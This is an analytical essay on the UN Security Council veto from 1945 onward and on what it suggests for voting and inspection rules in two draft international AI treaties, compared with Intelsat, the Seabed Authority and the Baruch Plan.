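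Evatt never intended to force a breakdown. Dee writes that Evatt expected to lose American support without a veto and planned to vote for the Charter even if his amendments failed. Another cable, also headed *Forde and Evatt to Chifley*, describes a discussion of tactics in which one aim was to avoid anything that might make the Soviet Union withdraw or refuse to sign.

Dependence on the United States may have influenced others. Rockefeller had told his colleagues in May that he could probably get every Latin American vote for the formula, and the Brazilian delegate had promised support if the Americans asked for it. The votes of Colombia and Cuba showed that he was too confident. Delegates from several Spanish-speaking countries later resented the charge that they had abstained under pressure.

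The threat of "no veto, no Charter" was believable for the use of force but much weaker for investigations and recommendations, because several American delegates wanted to give way on those and Cadogan had at first thought investigations were already exempt from the veto. The smaller states could not safely test the threat because they could not tell which of the sponsors' demands were essential, and if they guessed wrong they would have no organisation.

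### What the smaller states obtained

Australia proposed 38 amendments. By Dee's count, the conference adopted 26 of them in full or in principle or made them unnecessary through other changes. None of Evatt's amendments on the veto succeeded.

| What critics of the draft wanted | What they obtained |
|---|---|
| No veto over peaceful settlement | Nothing |
| No veto over discussion | The sponsors' assurance of 7 June |
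| An Assembly free to discuss international affairs | The right to discuss anything within the scope of the Charter, but not to make recommendations on a dispute before the Council unless it asks |
| Power for three quarters of the Assembly to take over a dispute that the Council had neglected | Nothing |
| Regional defence without the Council's permission | A right of self-defence until the Council acts |
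| Charter amendments with the consent of only three permanent members | The possibility of a review conference |

The smaller states did best when a great power took their side. The United States supported them on free discussion and eventually on the Assembly's powers. In the dispute over those powers, Evatt gave the Soviet delegation three versions of a text and demanded that it accept one. Britain supplied the wording on self-defence.

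The Assembly's powers have grown since then. In 1950 it adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution, which the United States sponsored after Soviet vetoes blocked the Council. The resolution lets the Assembly recommend economic or military measures when a veto prevents the Council from acting. This resembles the takeover power that the sponsors refused Evatt, though the Assembly still cannot order anyone to act.

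### Why the veto protects itself

The provision for a review conference has achieved much less. Under Article 109 of the Charter, two thirds of the Assembly and any seven members of the Council, now nine, can call a conference to review the Charter, and no permanent member can veto the call. If no conference had met by the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, a simple majority of the Assembly would be enough, still with any seven votes in the Council. The Assembly decided that year to hold a conference at an appropriate time, but it never has.

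Even a review conference could not have removed a permanent member's veto without that member's consent, because the conference's proposals take effect only when two thirds of the UN's members, including all the permanent members, have ratified them. Article 108, which governs ordinary amendments, requires the same ratification after a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly.

The Soviet Union wanted a fixed Charter. The Americans were more open to revision, but they would not let other states amend a treaty the Senate had approved. President Truman nevertheless told the closing session that the Charter had not been "poured into a fixed mold".

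Cuba tested that promise in 1946 by proposing a conference to reconsider the veto. Gromyko opposed any amendment and called unanimity the backbone of the organisation's existence, according to the Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946). The United States also voted against the conference, and even against a committee to study the Charter. The United Nations (1946) record of the debate shows that the Philippine delegate said he was confused to hear the Americans denounce the veto and vote to keep it. The Assembly instead settled for an Australian resolution urging restraint in using the veto, which passed by 36 votes to 6, with China and France among the 11 abstainers (Australian Delegation to the United Nations, 1946).

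### The veto in use

Evatt's fear that the veto would block diplomacy soon came true. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations reported that in 1946 the Soviet delegate voted against three recommendations on Franco's Spain that each had nine or ten votes in favour. According to a United Nations committee record, a veto also stopped an Australian draft on Greece that blamed nobody and asked the parties to resume diplomatic relations and negotiate. The Soviet Union vetoed 37 membership applications during the Cold War, by Security Council Report's count.

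The Council treats a permanent member's absence like an abstention, so neither counts as a veto. In 1950 the Soviet Union boycotted the Council because the Chinese Nationalists still held China's seat, so it could not veto the resolutions on the Korean War that the Council passed in June and July. The Soviet delegate returned in August. The enlargement of the Council in 1965 left all five vetoes unchanged.

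Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments by the end of 2025. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 of them, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 21 and France 18. The other two were cast in private meetings and are not in the national totals. The 1990s had the fewest vetoed drafts of any decade, with ten. The year 2024 alone had seven, the most since 1986. Of the four vetoes in 2025, the United States cast two on the war in Gaza and Russia cast two on amendments to a text about Ukraine.

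Because the veto is so unlikely to be abolished, reformers mostly try to make it more embarrassing to use. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met after each veto to debate the situation concerned, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Other proposals ask the permanent members not to veto draft resolutions on mass atrocities. Security Council Report also discusses reviving the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from voting on it. Stalin accepted that rule at Yalta, but the Council has since let it lapse.

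## What other bodies and draft AI treaties give the powers they need

States that found an international organisation have to decide how many members it takes to block a decision. If any one member can do so, states risk little by joining, but the organisation will struggle to act. Majority voting makes it easier to act but gives states that expect to be outvoted a reason to stay away. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review of the research, cites the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, who describe a trade-off in which a higher required majority makes decisions harder to reach but also makes it harder for some members to exploit the rest. Giving strong states more votes makes joining more attractive to them but leaves weak states more exposed to exploitation.

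Founders have resolved the trade-off in different ways. Of the international organisations founded since 1944, about 45 per cent used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted votes, according to figures from Blake and Payton cited in the same review. Security organisations were more likely than others to require unanimity. In a separate survey of about a thousand delegates to some fifty organisations, respondents thought bodies that decide by consensus were worse at solving problems.

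Great powers sometimes join international bodies without a veto. Western governments accepted equal votes in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade because it was mostly a forum for negotiation and members could easily leave. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose board of 35 decides by majority or two-thirds votes. But the agency cannot punish a state that breaks the rules and can only refer the case to the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes. Great powers are probably most likely to insist on a veto when a body can impose serious burdens on members that cannot easily leave.

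### Intelsat's temporary American veto

Intelsat, founded in 1964, built the first global system of communications satellites. It gave members votes in proportion to their expected use of the system, measured by long-distance telephone traffic. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. (The two figures do not quite fit. New members could take at most 17 per cent of the votes, which would have cut 60.1 to 49.9, so the starting share was probably nearer 61.)

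Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. The United States could therefore block any of them alone. The European members could also block them by voting together, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them. But for decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days. Europe could therefore delay these decisions for 60 days, but could not stop them if Canada, Australia and Japan all sided with the United States. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

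The United States had the technology and money to build a satellite system without Intelsat, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing a system on other countries would have spoiled that. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. Intelsat's voting shares matched these bargaining positions.

In return for these favourable terms, the United States had to promise to renegotiate them. The definitive Intelsat agreements of 1973 capped its share of the votes at 40 per cent. That was still enough to block a two-thirds vote, but the new board could also pass a decision if all but three of its governors agreed, whatever their share of the votes. The United States lost its individual veto but stayed in. Intelsat is good evidence that a leading power can accept a veto with an end date, though the stakes were lower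 than in 1945, because Intelsat could not commit countries to war and armed forces had their own satellite systems.

### Two refusals

The International Seabed Authority licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The lack of weighted voting is at most part of the reason the United States has stayed out, though Forethought gives it as the explanation in its overview. When Ronald Reagan rejected the original terms in 1982, he objected to the voting rules, but also to limits on production, compulsory transfers of mining technology and amendments that could bind the United States without its consent.

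A 1994 agreement met most of these objections. It divided the Authority's 36-member council into chambers, including one for four large consumers of minerals, and reserved a seat in that chamber for the United States. A substantive decision needs two thirds of the whole council and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. The United States would therefore have needed two allies in its chamber to block a decision. It could have blocked alone any decision on sharing mining revenue, because the council must be unanimous on those. Bill Clinton's administration signed the agreement, but the Senate did not vote on it for more than two decades. The Senate was the obstacle, as it had been with the League of Nations, and opponents there had complaints about sovereignty and royalties that no voting rule would have settled.

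The Baruch Plan is a more direct test, because it would have taken away a veto the great powers already held. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. He insisted that no state should be able to use the veto to escape punishment for violations. On 30 December the commission adopted a report along these lines by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the commission could only recommend, and the scheme was useless without Soviet participation. In June 1948 a Soviet veto stopped the Security Council from approving the commission's work.

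The Soviet Union objected to several parts of the plan, including the veto clause. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union, which was secretly building its own bomb, would have had to admit inspectors. The Soviet government might well have refused even with its veto intact. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, who had chaired the committee behind an earlier version of the plan, thought the clause needlessly provocative, since if a great power seized atomic plants, the others would have to consider war whatever the Council's voting rule.

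How badly a government wants a veto depends partly on how often it expects to be outvoted. Within a year of signing the Charter, the United States offered in this plan to give up its own veto over atomic violations. At the time, it could expect to win most votes, and the Soviet Union could not.

### A council of two powers

Many proposals for AI institutions do not specify a voting rule. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals and listed the choice between consensus and simple majority as an open question. Two newer drafts are specific enough to analyse.

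The first comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that bans any training run using more than 10^24 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Runs above 10^22 need the approval of American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, governs by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that administers the treaty.

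A veto in this council can protect the treaty, since neither government could loosen the limits without the other's agreement. Deadlock would leave the ban on large training runs in force, whereas in the Security Council it usually means that nothing happens to the offender.

But neither could tighten them, and a fixed limit may become weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a run at the legal limit could achieve what would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. The treaty also bans research on such improvements, which should slow them but might not stop them completely. The head of the technical body can tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council agrees to keep it, so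 one government could end it by withholding its agreement.

Inspections raise the same question as Dumbarton Oaks, whether a state may vote on a dispute to which it is a party. Under Article X any party can ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but the council must approve it by consensus, and no clause excludes the member under suspicion from the decision. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections of their own data centres. Even after approval, the inspected state has a say in choosing the inspectors. The council also needs consensus to find that a member has violated the treaty. These rules are closer to Stalin's position in 1944 than to the Yalta formula, which required a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on settling it peacefully.

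Article X offers a partial remedy, because a veto that kept inspectors out of a building would not stop the other side from gathering evidence about what was inside. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort with their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned. Parties also promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote surveillance, and they must protect whistleblowers.

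Article XII goes much further by letting a party with credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, without the council's permission. The council reviews each action afterwards, again by consensus. At Yalta the great powers gained the right to veto enforcement against themselves, but under this draft they could veto an inspection and not an attack. That gives a government a strong reason to let inspectors in. If it refuses anyway, its rival has to either trust it or strike a nuclear power, a choice that inspections are supposed to spare governments.

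The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues give as their model for challenge inspections, has a better rule. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and neither the accused state nor its accuser votes. A council of two could not copy this exactly, since nobody would be left to vote, but it could make inspection the default and require both members to agree to cancel an inspection.

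Scher and colleagues justify the council by "underlying geopolitical realities", which is the buy-in argument, though they do not cite Yalta. They say the council emulates the governing board of the nuclear non-proliferation system, by which they must mean the IAEA's board. That board is a poor match because it has 35 members and no vetoes. The American-Soviet missile treaties they also cite are closer, since each side had to consent to the terms and checked the other's compliance itself.

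### A project with an American majority

Forethought's plan for an international AGI project, drafted by the philosopher William MacAskill in January 2026, would build AGI rather than prevent it. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would be reserved for countries that comply with the plan's limits on training, and the remaining 23 per cent would be offered for sale.

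Votes are allocated by equity, and most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. No permanent member of the Security Council can do this, since a veto only blocks decisions. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, need both two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

This rule would give the American allies real power. The United States could block any major decision alone, but passing one would take six of the nine founders, so it would need five others, and any four of the other eight could block it. If a proposal meets the votes test, 93 combinations of founders including the United States would satisfy the founders test, and each of the other founders is indispensable in 35 of them, or 38 per cent. A non-permanent member of the original Security Council was indispensable in only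 9 per cent of winning combinations.

The votes test is less secure than it looks. If all the equity counts, the United States needs another 14.7 points, almost exactly what the other eight founders hold. But companies can buy equity without getting votes, and the plan sells the 23 per cent in stages, so some of it would have no owner at first. It is also unclear whether countries outside the project could vote with their reserved share. If equity without votes drops out of the total, the American share rises:

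| Equity that carries votes | Total points | American share of votes | Two thirds without any other state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| All except the reserved 10 points | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| All except the 23 points for sale | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

In the last two cases, only the founders test would keep the United States from making major decisions alone. The draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits that test and requires only two thirds of the votes. The omission may be an oversight, but under that text the allies could lose every formal check they have.

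The plan also includes physical checks meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, and these might matter more than votes if it tried. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that disable the project's data centres, although the plan does not specify whether one leader could act alone. If the technology allows, two thirds of the founding members would also have to agree before anyone could decrypt the finished model.

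China is not a founder, because MacAskill presumes that the United States would not accept it as one. It could join later and buy equity, but even the whole 23 per cent would leave it short of the third of votes needed to block a major decision. The plan thus applies the buy-in argument to only one of the two leading AI powers. It relies on benefits and the threat of exclusion from AI trade to restrain China, and MacAskill admits that leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict. A project to build AGI can leave China out, but Scher and colleagues cannot, because they propose a worldwide ban, which cannot work without it.

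### How AI differs from 1945

The governments that demanded a veto in 1945 commanded the armies they were worried about. But private companies develop most advanced AI, so a government's promise means little unless it can control them. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states still make the decisions in international AI bodies, even when companies take part. But those bodies mostly produce non-binding commitments, which do not test whether a state can make a company stop. A better reason to think governments can control companies is that they can use their own laws. Forethought's note on world government points out that a state can monitor a company within its borders and take it over by force if necessary. Both draft treaties depend on governments being willing to use such powers.

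The ranking of AI powers may also change faster than that of military powers did. A treaty can allow for this by assigning seats by capability instead of naming the holders. The IAEA reserves 13 of its 35 board seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. With AI, however, a country could earn a seat by building the systems the treaty is meant to limit.

Reweighting votes is harder when the strongest member can block the change. In the International Monetary Fund, a change to members' quotas, which determine their votes, needs 85 per cent of the total vote, and only the United States has enough votes to block it alone. Forethought's overview reports that this requirement is holding up a correction that would give China and Europe more votes. The Charter's amendment rule likewise lets any permanent member block a change to voting in the Security Council.

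Time limits are the usual answer. Forethought's AGI plan calls for definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But a deadline for talks does not end the interim terms if the talks fail. The UN Charter also provided for a review conference, which never met. Intelsat's talks succeeded partly because the interim agreement obliged the United States to convene them, and because a two-thirds majority could settle the remaining disputes. An AI treaty would need something similar, or a rule that the veto lapses if negotiators fail. Even that might not be enough. Forethought itself thinks the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. By the time the interim terms ran out, the country with most of the votes might have little reason to give them up, and other countries might be unable to force it to.

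States without a veto need some reason to comply, and in AI their compliance may be essential. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Under their draft, members can keep using AI chips under supervision, while outsiders face the threat of sanctions or worse. Members can leave with a year's notice, but they must first give up or disable their large chip clusters. They also have no vote on amendments, which take effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees. The smaller states of 1945 were better placed, because an amendment to the Charter needs ratification by two thirds of all members.

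Forethought's plan offers outsiders more. Countries that refrain from training very large models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its profits and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They might not believe the promise, because they would have no vote to enforce it.

A more generous approach would offer equal terms of entry, giving any state that accepted the same limits and inspections the same rights as the founders. Intelsat's interim agreement went part of the way by requiring the final arrangements to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, and to give all parties a part in making policy. Equal terms fit poorly with individual vetoes, since each new member would be another government able to block any decision. They fit better with a rule like Forethought's founders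 test, under which several members must act together to block a decision.

No AI body founded since 2025 is known to give a state a veto. The most ambitious is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, whose founding agreement was signed in July 2026 by 29 countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia. At the launch António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The organisation admits later entrants, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks after the founders, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes the organisation's aims but not its voting rule, so it is unclear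 whether China or any other member can block decisions.

The United Nations has also created a scientific panel on AI and a regular intergovernmental dialogue. The UN's draft of their terms, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), covers only non-military AI. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue hosts discussion, but neither can order a government to stop a training run or open a data centre to inspectors, so a leading AI power can take part in both without needing a veto.
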